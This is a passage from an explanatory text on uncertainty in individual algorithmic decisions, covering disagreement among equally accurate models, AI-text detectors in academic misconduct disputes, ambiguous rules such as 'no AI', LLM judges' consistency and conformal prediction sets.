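5. Run the same models on old cases with known answers, and count how often innocent cases produce a split at least as unfavourable.

The last step is to use the split among the models as evidence. If 2% of human-written lab reports are flagged by at least 8 of the 10 models, the tester can use that rate in place of the false positive rate in the odds form of Bayes' theorem, provided they also measure how often at least 8 models flag an AI-written report.

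Training ten models gives only a rough estimate of how often this training process produces a model that flags the case. If 8 of 10 flag it, the true share might be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If 80 of 100 flag it, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Cooper and colleagues typically trained 101 models.

A tester should choose the tolerance as carefully as the number of models. Marx and colleagues recommend making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in actual use. If a decision can bring a penalty, the tester should also apply a tolerance to the false positive rate, since two detectors with the same overall accuracy can have very different false positive rates.

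Retraining only samples from the set, so it can miss a model that would have disagreed. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, Marx and colleagues' software searches directly for the most accurate classifier that reverses a particular person's prediction. If that classifier's accuracy is within the tolerance, the person's result depends on the choice of model. Nobody can search the whole set this way for a large neural network.

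### What an outsider can do

A student or a banned user has neither the training data nor the code needed to run this test, and studying the one deployed model would not help. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplicity, where equally accurate models disagree on a case, becomes visible only when someone compares several models. The best remedy is to ask the institution to have the vendor run the test, since the vendor can do so much more easily than anyone else.

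Failing that, an outsider can run the disputed text through other classifiers for the same task. Newby's parents did this with two detectors, and both disagreed with Turnitin's, though nobody had shown that the three were equally accurate on essays like his. Gomez and colleagues began by comparing the accuracy of eight public classifiers of toxic text, which ranged from 56% to 83% on one dataset. If the worst of these disagrees with the best, the worst is probably wrong. An outsider should therefore first test each classifier on texts of the same kind whose authorship is certain, and report every classifier tried, whatever its result.

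A person who can submit texts to the product can also replace a few words with synonyms and check whether the flag remains. A flag that disappears after three such changes has little evidence behind it. The changes have to stay small, because a thoroughly edited text belongs to a different group with its own false positive rate. Replacing words is a cruder version of the method in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026), which slightly disturbs the model's numerical representation of an input and measures how far each model's prediction moves.

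### How often models split

How often equally accurate classifiers agree varies widely with the task. On COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, a more flexible type of model that combines many decision trees. Nearly a quarter of the people in the test data had a self-consistency of about 0.5, meaning the models split about evenly on them. Average error rates differed little between racial groups, so an audit of those averages would have missed this disagreement.

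The experiment by Gomez and colleagues is the best known on content moderation, but it is dated because its models were much smaller than the language models that platforms have begun to use. They retrained the most accurate of the eight public classifiers 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 models that were not measurably worse than the original. These 35 models did not all agree on 34% of the posts in four datasets of toxic and harmless text. They also retrained a second classifier 20 times and kept 16 models, which did not all agree on 24% of the posts.

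Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, which overstates the result. Their measure counts a post if even one of the 35 models disagrees with the rest, and adding models can only raise it. Two models drawn at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts. When the models split, the average was about 86% to 14%, or 30 models against 5, while a fair coin would split them about evenly. Still, a user whose post 5 models would remove and 30 would leave up has a serious complaint if the platform happens to use one of the 5.

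For two further datasets, Gomez and colleagues had labels from several human annotators for each text. The models disagreed more often where the annotators did too, and an unclear rule may explain some of that disagreement. But the models also disagreed about posts on which the annotators were unanimous, and neither the wording of the rule nor the difficulty of the content explains those cases well. This also means that a person could quickly settle some of the cases whose outcome depends on a random seed.

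In medical imaging, the share of cases on which equally accurate classifiers disagree can vary widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 classifiers, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. Within each group, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. The models disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

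Prison staff in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring systems that add up points, as possible replacements for RisCanvi. They collected 78 systems within a tolerance of 1% on the training data and with similar gaps in error rates between groups. For 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 systems agreed in nearly 70% of cases, and self-consistency averaged 91%.

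The models could have agreed much less. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest average self-consistency possible for a given number of models and error rate. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate here, it is about 0.54. The 78 models were not near-copies of each other, since they gave many features quite different weights. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to overlapping errors and suggest that their extra requirements helped, including one that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score.

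They also tried giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produced. This policy wrongly rated 28% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% under a typical single scoring system. But it missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%.

### Disagreement from weak models

A large split can simply mean that the models are poor. When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong. The share of cases on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which gives the bound that Marx and colleagues prove:

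discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε.

This weakens the content moderation result, but only partly. The original classifier that Gomez and colleagues retrained was 83% accurate on one of the four datasets but only 58% to 68% accurate on the other three, which left a lot of room for disagreement. Even on the dataset with 83% accuracy, at least two models disagreed on 29% of the posts.

The ultrasound figure has a similar weakness. The researchers had 546 images for training and 156 for testing. With so few test images, their statistical rule could not distinguish the best model, which was wrong 7% of the time, from one that was wrong almost 18% of the time. Such a rule counts more models as equally accurate when there are fewer test images. Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger version of one network. On ultrasounds and eye scans, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more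 accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 13 and 10 points respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

An accurate classifier can still leave many flags open to doubt. In the pool where AI wrote 10% of the essays, the detector in the first table makes 190 mistakes in 10,000 essays. Another detector with the same error rates could disagree with it on at most 380 essays, or 3.8%. But 190 of those disagreements could be among the 990 essays that the first detector flags, so up to 19% of its flags could depend on which of the two detectors the university bought.

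### Reconciling two models

Developers can also use disagreement between models to see where to look for mistakes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a procedure for this, and the previous section's argument that widespread disagreement cannot last is based on that procedure. It requires two models that output probabilities and a set of cases with known outcomes that neither model trained on.

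First, choose how large a gap counts as substantial, say 10 percentage points, and find every case where the two models' probabilities differ by more than that. Separate the cases where the first model gives the higher probability from those where the second does. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of cases that belong to the category. The two averages are more than 10 points apart, so at least one model must be off by more than 5 points on average. Pick the model and group where a correction would help most, and shift all of that model's predictions there by its average error. Then look for disagreements again.

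Suppose a university has 10,000 essays of known authorship. For 1,000 of them, one detector gives an average probability of 0.9 that AI wrote the essay, and another gives 0.4. AI wrote 600 of the 1,000, so the first detector is too high by 0.3 on average and the second is too low by 0.2. The university corrects the first by subtracting 0.3 from its predictions for those essays. Shifting predictions by their average error reduces their mean squared error by the square of that average. Since these essays are 10% of the total, the first detector's mean squared error over all 10,000 falls by 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009. Correcting the second detector on the same essays would reduce its overall mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004.

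As in multicalibration, each correction lowers the squared error, so the process must end. It stops only when the number of cases on which the models differ substantially is below a limit chosen in advance. This is consistent with the large disagreements Marx and colleagues found on COMPAS, because they considered only linear classifiers, and correcting a linear classifier can produce a model that isn't linear.

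The guarantee covers most people but not any particular person. Correcting a model requires a region with enough cases to measure an average outcome. A single student has only one outcome, either 0 or 1, which cannot show whether 90% or 40% was the right probability for her. Roth and colleagues discuss an imaginary man, Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise that few people share his position, so it is practical for an institution to send such cases to experts or use whichever prediction favours the person.

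Even that guarantee requires roughly 800,000 cases with known outcomes, before counting some smaller factors, if no more than about a tenth of cases are to have a gap above 10 points. This is a worst-case figure, and real models may need far fewer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) adapts the procedure to ordinary datasets. Its version starts with the pairs of models that disagree most and accepts a correction only if it improves predictions on held-out data. After these corrections, disagreement often fell close to zero.

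Roth and colleagues also describe how outsiders can use the same idea. A critic names a group for which the model's average prediction looks wrong, and the developer checks this on data set aside for the purpose. If the group and the error are both large enough, the developer must correct the model. An association of second-language students could challenge a detector this way, but with only 20 lab reports, it would probably have too little data to succeed.

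### Shared errors and hidden splits

Reconciliation starts from disagreement, so it cannot find a mistake that both models make. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own version. Roth and colleagues likewise promise only that the models will agree, not that they will be correct. For example, two models can agree that the chance of rain is 50% every day, even if a better forecaster could predict which days will be wet.

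The retraining test has the same limitation. If a detector's training data contain hardly any lab reports by second-language writers, 100 models trained on resampled versions of those data may all flag the student's report for the same bad reason, because resampling cannot add writers missing from the original data. On chest X-rays, Lockfisch and colleagues found images that their models consistently misclassified, and these errors remained even when a group of models decided only the cases on which all its members agreed. In the Catalan study, a typical single scoring system was right about 65% of the time on the test cases, so systems that agree 91% of the time must often be wrong together. Detectors from different developers can also share a weakness, as when all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays by non-native speakers.

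The fifth step of the test is therefore more important when the models are unanimous than when they split. If all 100 models flag the report, the reviewer should check how often all 100 also flag human-written reports by similar students.

Developers often average the scores of several models, which usually improves accuracy and makes results more stable, but the average can hide disagreement between the models. If eight models give a report a score of 0.7 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.58, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Ten models that all gave 0.58 would produce the same average, so someone who sees only the combined score cannot tell the two situations apart. With few models, the combined answer can also depend on chance. Banerjee and colleagues note that two small groups of models, trained in the same way, can have averages on opposite sides of the threshold.

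Cooper and colleagues and Lockfisch and colleagues both let the combined classifier abstain when its members disagree too much. Banerjee and colleagues decide which cases need human review using both the distance of the average score from the threshold and the effect of small disturbances to the input. In their experiments, fewer wrong predictions escaped review than with a single model, though the number of reviews rose moderately. These methods require the individual scores, so a vendor that averages several models should keep each model's score for every flagged case.

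Cavus warns that someone could manipulate one person's result by choosing among defensible models, or among ways of calibrating them, while the overall performance figures stay acceptable. In a dispute over an essay, an institution could rerun a detector with new settings until it flags the essay, or a student could try detectors until one clears it. A reviewer can guard against both by asking each side to list every model and setting it tried, with the dates and results.

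## Separating doubt about the facts from doubt about the rule

Suppose all 100 retrained detectors flag the lab report, and the student explains that she wrote it herself and ran it through Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also rewrite text. Her university's rule is "no AI". Even a complete recording of her screen might not settle the case, because she and the university could agree on everything she did and still disagree about whether the rule forbids it. Factual doubt is doubt about what happened, while interpretive doubt is doubt about what a rule means and arises when the rule has more than one reasonable interpretation.

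A complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, involved both kinds of doubt. The OIA summarised it in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Turnitin had identified a lot of AI-generated content in an international student's coursework, so the university held a viva, an oral examination on the work. The university concluded that the student did not understand the work well and had not shown that they wrote it, and gave the work a zero. The student appealed, saying that the viva came so long after submission that they no longer remembered the work well. They also said they had used Grammarly, but thought this was allowed because English was not their first language. The university rejected the appeal because "the grounds had not been met".

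The delay affects the evidence about the facts, since a poor viva months later is weak evidence about who wrote the work. Whether the student was allowed to use Grammarly is a question about the rule, which no viva could have answered. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had not meaningfully considered what the student said about Grammarly, and recommended that the university look at the case afresh. The OIA did not decide whether the rules allowed Grammarly.

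In another complaint, the doubt was mainly about the facts. A university panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts, but according to the transcript, the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms (OIA, 2025). The university could have reduced the doubt by reading the transcript properly and asking for notes and drafts, as it had committed to do in its own procedures. A third student admitted using AI to help write a dissertation and had not declared it on a form that asked about any AI use. There was little doubt about either the facts or the rule, and the OIA (2025) found that complaint not justified.

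### A grid for "no AI"

The grid shows how the two kinds of doubt combine when a student hands in an essay under a rule that says only "no AI". Each row is something the student might have done, and each column is a reading of the rule.

| What the student did | Reading: no generated text | Reading: no AI assistance at all |
|---|---|---|
| Used no tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Had Grammarly correct the grammar | Allowed | **Violation** |
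| Had Grammarly rewrite sentences | **Violation** | **Violation** |
| Had AI generate the whole essay | **Violation** | **Violation** |

The readings lead to different answers only in the second row, but real disputes arise there. EdSurge's *Can Using a Grammar Checker Set Off AI-Detection Software?* (2024) describes a student called Stevens at the University of North Georgia who was accused of having AI write a paper. She said she wrote it herself, using only Grammarly's standard grammar and spelling checks. According to *The Grammarly Girl*, a case study based partly on her account, the syllabus said students were not to use AI. Grammarly began as a checker for spelling, grammar and punctuation but now advertises "free AI writing assistance", so either reading of the syllabus is reasonable. Stevens says the university later emailed all its students to warn that papers checked with such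 tools were being flagged for AI. That warning about the detector's behavior doesn't settle what the rule forbids.

Suppose a reviewer has looked at the flag, the drafts and the viva, and assigns a 10% probability that the student used no tool, 50% that she used grammar correction, 25% rewriting and 15% full generation. The probability of a violation is then 40% if the rule bans generated text and 90% if it bans all AI assistance. The student then produces a screen recording proving that she used only grammar correction, and the two probabilities become 0% and 100%. The recording removes all doubt about the facts, but the answer now depends entirely on how the rule is interpreted. If it had shown her generating the whole essay, both probabilities would be 100% and nobody would need to decide what "no AI" means.

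Doubt about the rule calls for evidence about the rule, such as the syllabus, what the lecturer said in class, and how the university decided earlier cases. Sometimes that evidence doesn't settle what the rule means, and someone with authority has to choose a reading. The OIA's *Casework note* on such complaints makes the university responsible for proving what the student did and for making clear to students which uses of AI are acceptable. The note adds that a student's first language or a disability may have affected their understanding of what was allowed.

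Choosing a column doesn't remove all doubt about the rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a blurred edge. The grid's columns show the separate meanings of an ambiguous term. The line between correcting a sentence and rewriting it is vague, and a student whose tool replaced every fifth word may fall on either side.

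### What detectors count as AI text

A detector's published error rate depends on which texts its testers decided to count as AI-generated. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) measured how much that decision matters in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*. They had 99 people write texts in an editor that recorded every edit and every request to a language model. They kept 362 of the texts, and the recordings showed which words came from AI and what the writer had asked for. They then tested ten detectors on these texts under several definitions of AI-generated text.

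One definition counts a sentence as AI-generated if at least half of it came from AI. Another excludes AI sentences that result from a request to polish the language. The table shows how two commercial detectors performed under each definition. The F1 score combines a detector's sensitivity and the reliability of its flags into one number, with 1 the best possible.

| Detector | Measure | Any AI sentence counts | Polishing allowed |
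|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | F1 score | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| GPTZero | False positive rate | 18% | 54% |
| Pangram | F1 score | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Pangram | False positive rate | 34% | 60% |

The texts and the detectors' answers were the same in both columns. Only the correct answers changed, so flags on polished sentences went from hits to false positives. The exact figures call for some caution because the researchers counted a missing GPTZero verdict on a sentence as an error, and F1 scores tend to fall when violations become rarer. But the detectors see only the finished text, not the request behind it, so they have no direct way to tell a permitted sentence from a forbidden one.

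The definition also helps explain why GPTZero had a false positive rate of 11.5% on whole documents in this study but flagged virtually none of the old applications that Isley and colleagues gave it. Dycke and colleagues treated a document as human if AI had written less than half of it, and counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdict as a flag. Someone who reads "no AI" as a total ban would consider many of those false positives correct flags.

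Once the researchers fixed the definition, people could apply it. Two people independently judged whether 70 AI sentences broke the polishing rule, and their agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A university that allows grammar correction could write its rule just as precisely. It would then need an error rate measured under that rule, because the rate on the vendor's website may assume a stricter rule.

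### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

Content moderation has the same problem with terms such as "hate speech". Developers usually ask several people to label each post and keep the majority's answer, so a post that splits ten annotators six to four gets the same label as one on which all ten agree. Such splits are common. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

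The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of labels and test classifiers against it. One way, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful and 40% don't, a classifier that predicts 95% and 5% has a distance of 0.35 + 0.35, or 0.70. One that predicts 55% and 45% has a distance of 0.10. Both predictions match the majority label, but only the second reflects how much the annotators disagree.

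Some of this disagreement is carelessness, which more labels would average out. But a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found lasting disagreement in natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, much as a moderator judges whether a post falls under a rule. People kept disagreeing about many sentence pairs even when the researchers collected more judgements or provided more context.

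A split among annotators therefore suggests interpretive doubt, but it can have other causes. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the variation in the labels, the part of it that depends on people's perspectives, and how consistently each annotator works. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the text, the task and the annotators. A reviewer who sees a six-to-four split should ask the annotators for their reasons. If four of them missed a line in the post, the doubt was factual, and showing them the line should end it.

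### Measuring how far a rule divides its readers

A rule's author needs to know how much people disagree about the rule itself. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of this, called DELTA, in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. It starts with a list of concrete cases. Each rater in a group answers two questions about every case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it?

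The two answers don't always mirror each other. One of their examples is the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework", applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. A rater may feel that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this. A rater who says only that the rule permits the case scores 1, one who says only that it prohibits the case scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. If x̄ is the raters' average score, the disagreement on that case is

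d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

For each case, d is 0 when every rater gives the same clear answer and 1 when their answers average 0.5. The average can be 0.5 because the raters split evenly or because none of them can tell, and the researchers give a formula that separates the two. The rule's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

Here are invented answers from ten lecturers about the four rows of the grid. The lecturers first judge the rule "no AI", then a longer one, "AI may correct spelling and grammar but may not write or reword sentences."

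| Case | "No AI": say permitted | Disagreement | Longer rule: say permitted | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Grammar correction | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Rewriting | 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Full generation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DELTA score | | 0.41 | | 0.18 |

The longer rule is less ambiguous, at least for these lecturers and these cases. The scores would change with other cases, so DELTA can only compare rules that the same kind of raters judged on the same cases.

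Human raters are expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had a language model play raters with different backgrounds. They compared the results with answers from American adults on 20 university speech policies. The two rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a moderate correlation of 0.48, in a single subject area. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. A university can use simulated raters to find cases worth discussing, but it should put those cases to real lecturers and students before relying on the simulated answers.

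He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used language models as the readers from the start. They took 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and asked five other models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For each conversation they measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges says the rule was followed, and the rest say it was broken, the entropy is

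H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Like DELTA's d, this measure is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split. With five judges, it is 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when two do. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%. These figures overstate how often the rules have two reasonable readings, because a single dissent is enough to count a conversation, and that dissent may come from a model's mistake or from chance differences in its training.

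The researchers also wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on how lawyers read statutes. The narrow strategy is to apply the rule's literal words, the broad one is to follow its purpose, and the other ten are more specific legal maxims. Giving all five judges the same strategy usually made them agree more. Without instructions, all five tended towards broad readings on average. A model like these might well treat grammar correction as a breach of "no AI", although nobody at the university had chosen that reading.

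Rewording the rules increased agreement even more. The researchers had one model apply each of the 12 strategies in turn, as if it were 12 different readers, and searched for wordings that made the verdicts agree more. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The reworded version required only that they not promote or condone it, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that never mentions cruelty satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, so some of the agreement may have come from weakening the requirement.

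A model's reading of one rule can also depend on which other rules it is shown. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested six judge models with 57 rules based on OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges were almost always more lenient about a rule when they saw it among the others. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it judged the rule on regulated advice alone, but no breach of any rule when it saw all 57. A banned user could therefore reasonably ask whether the platform's model judged the post against one rule or the whole policy.

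### When a machine judge changes its verdict

If a model's verdict changes with the wording of a rule, the rule may be unclear or the model may be unreliable. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tried to distinguish these two causes. Their judges were language models that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then ruled the actions safe or unsafe.

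The researchers rewrote the policy in five ways. Three rewrites changed the grammar, swapped words for synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front, and three human annotators all had to agree that these kept the meaning. The other two shifted the rule slightly, for instance from "must not" to "should avoid". People had already labelled each case under both a strict and a lenient standard, so the researchers knew which cases were ambiguous. They called a changed verdict unreasonable if the case was clear and the rewrite had kept the meaning, and explainable otherwise.

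Across four small commercial models, 53% to 72% of the verdict changes were explainable, 18% to 43% were unreasonable, and the rest were borderline. Rewrites that kept the meaning changed only 1% to 8% of all verdicts beyond what changed when the same models answered the identical question again.

The researchers treat 18% to 43% as an upper bound, because moving an exception might change which duty seems most important. Without that rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%. But the share could be higher in practice, because half of the cases they sampled from this benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the full set. A more typical sample would have more clear cases where unreasonable changes could occur.

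A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite that kept the meaning than it did when asked again. 31% of its changes were unreasonable, but most of those probably came from randomness and not from the wording. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one had a far larger effect than changing the wording. The five models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

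To test a disputed verdict, a reviewer can ask the model the same question several times, then ask again with the rule reworded but its meaning unchanged, and finally ask with each reading of the rule written out. If the verdict changes at either of the first two steps, the model is unreliable on this case. If it changes only at the last step, the verdict depends on how the rule is read, and the reviewer should take that question to whoever is responsible for the rule.

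### Ambiguity collapse and the case for consistency

Most systems return one verdict without running such a test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that this hides an unresolved dispute about meaning. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model processes a term with several legitimate meanings and applies only one, bypassing the argument people would normally have about it. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that contained "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model does not show that, and it makes someone's choice about what the law means look like a fact about the book.

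Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, and they don't object to every case in which a model does so. But they see three differences with models: a single model applies its reading to an enormous number of cases, users tend to take its answer as final, and there is usually no named person who gave reasons and no way to appeal. By contrast, a judge who decides whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" must explain the choice, and a later court can reject it.

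They criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement between judges as noise to remove. If reasonable people differ about what benefits humanity, a panel's disagreement reflects a real difference of opinion. If five models all gave the same answer, that would be more worrying in one respect, because it would suggest that only one answer was possible.

The reply is that consistent rulings have value even when other rulings would have been reasonable. If one lecturer allows Grammarly and another fails a student for using it, the penalty depends on who marked the essay. For this reason, as He and colleagues point out, legal systems use precedent, appeals and rules of interpretation to restrict how judges read statutes. They accept that ambiguity can be useful, for example in covering situations a rule's authors could not foresee, but think it is risky where no such constraints exist. Some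 people also defend ambiguity on the grounds that it helps opponents agree on a text, but Dong and colleagues found no reliable sign in four online public consultations that ambiguous proposals won wider support.

Both arguments are partly right, and they conflict less than they seem to. The case for consistency supports applying one reading to everyone, but it doesn't show that a model should choose the reading or that the choice can stay hidden. A university that announces in September that grammar correction is allowed can treat students consistently and still keep doubt about the rule separate from doubt about the facts. If a detector or a judge model applies one unannounced reading to every student, the results are equally consistent, but students can't learn the rule until they are penalised. A ruling in March that Grammarly counts as AI also gives no warning to a student who handed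 in her essay in February. Under a similar principle in criminal law, American courts can strike down a statute that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way to find hidden disputes. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. The stress test suggests this would work imperfectly, since models also change their verdicts on clear cases. Some of the cases sent back would result from a problem with the model, not the policy.

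### Sending divisive posts to a panel

Another approach is to predict when people will disagree. Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit usually decide cases alone, and in one study two moderators reviewing the same comment disagreed 23% of the time. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) note in *Venire* that users who see their post removed while similar ones stay up may feel singled out, and that inconsistent decisions make a community's rules harder to learn. Having a panel review every post would help but take far too much of the moderators' time.

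The Venire system learns from a log of past decisions how each moderator tends to rule. For each new post, it predicts every moderator's vote and recommends a panel if the predicted votes are split. In the stricter of two designs, the post stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves. They can also send a post to a panel even if Venire hasn't recommended one.

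A system has to predict disagreement among moderators directly, because a classifier's score measures it poorly. A score of 0.5 may mean that moderators would split, or that the classifier has seen few posts like this one, even though any moderator would decide it at once. Koshy and colleagues cite a proof by Raghu and colleagues that predicting disagreement directly is more accurate than deriving it from a classifier's output.

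In simulations on a large public dataset of toxic comments, Venire sent only a third of cases to a panel and was nearly as consistent as a panel reviewing every case. On a smaller dataset, where paid workers applied a real rule from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, it had to send 60% of cases to a panel. On both datasets, it did better than choosing cases for panel review at random. Researchers also watched moderators use the system on real posts, and the moderators found its recommendations helpful. These studies don't show how well it would work over months in a live community.

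Venire can find only disputes among moderators. If every moderator reads a rule one way and most users read it another, the system will predict agreement and won't recommend a panel. A majority vote also decides only the post under review, so the same dispute can return the next day unless the moderators rewrite the rule or publish their reading of it.

A university with forty disputes a year has too few decisions to train such a system, but it doesn't need one. Before term starts, it can show the four rows of the grid to ten lecturers and ten students, and rewrite the "no AI" rule if they disagree about whether it bans Grammarly.

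## Writing down the uncertainty of a single case

By the end of an inquiry, a reviewer may have an error rate for the relevant group, conflicting results from several models, and two possible readings of the rule. If the reviewer records only "76% likely to be AI-written", someone handling an appeal can't tell where the uncertainty comes from. The table compares four ways to record it, using an invented essay as the example.

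| Form | Example | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 76% | How strongly the evidence points one way | The group and data behind the figure, and the reading of the rule |
| Range | 46% to 93% | How far the answer moves under other defensible assumptions | Which assumptions produce each end |
| Prediction set | "AI-written or human-written", at a 1% error level | Which labels the data cannot rule out | Which of the listed labels is likelier |
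| Verdict for each reading | Not shown if the rule allows grammar correction, shown if it bans it | Whether the outcome depends on the rule | How firm the facts are under each reading |

Uncertainty is easiest to use when it is written as a single probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that someone who has a calibrated probability and no other information can decide whether to act just by comparing it with the threshold at which acting becomes worthwhile. A prediction set doesn't provide such a rule because it doesn't rank the labels it contains.

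A single probability can also help sort many cases. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, classified virus particles used in gene therapy and set aside the least certain 34.5% of predictions. These included 72.5% of the errors. Of the predictions they kept, 6.9% were wrong, and they could not tell which ones from the probabilities.

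### Chance and lack of knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data would remove only the epistemic kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is doubtful.

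A popular way to measure the two parts uses several models' probabilities for the same case. It relies on entropy, the measure of disagreement that He and colleagues used for their panels of judges:

entropy of the average probability = average entropy of the models + remainder.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right is supposed to be the aleatoric part, and the remainder the epistemic part. If ten detectors all give an essay a 50% chance of being AI-written, the total is 1 and all of it counts as aleatoric. If five give 1% and five give 99%, the average is still 50%, so the total is still 1. But each detector is now nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08, so only 0.08 counts as aleatoric and the other 0.92 counts as epistemic.

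Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that this division does not hold up. Researchers have used the two words for many different quantities, some of which describe a model's beliefs and others the data it predicts. The formula only estimates how much doubt further data would remove, and the estimate can be far off when the models have seen little data. Results from two earlier studies suggest that it would have been more accurate there to assume more data would remove all the doubt than to rely on the formula. For example, ten detectors that never trained on a lab report by a second-language writer might all output 50%. That doubt would count as irreducible under the formula, although training on a few hundred such reports might remove most of it.

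Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition makes the reducible part of uncertainty depend on which new data someone would collect. This suits a disputed essay, because who wrote it is already a fact and no chance remains in the outcome. A reviewer may never settle the question from the finished text alone, but may settle it in an afternoon by asking for the drafts. It is therefore more useful for a record to name the evidence that would reduce the doubt than to report an aleatoric and an epistemic percentage. Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's own uncertainty doesn't show whether to trust the model. Judging that requires testing the model on cases with known answers.

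### How to build a prediction set

Conformal prediction uses such tests to turn a classifier's scores into a list of labels with a guaranteed error rate. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Hold out some cases with known answers that the classifier did not train on, say 99 essays.
2. Give each held-out essay a nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier fits the true answer badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If it gave "human-written" 90% for an essay that a student wrote, the score is 0.1.
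3. Choose an error level α, say 10%. With n held-out cases, put their scores in order and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest of the 99, and it becomes the threshold.
4. For a new essay, calculate the nonconformity score of each possible label, and list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

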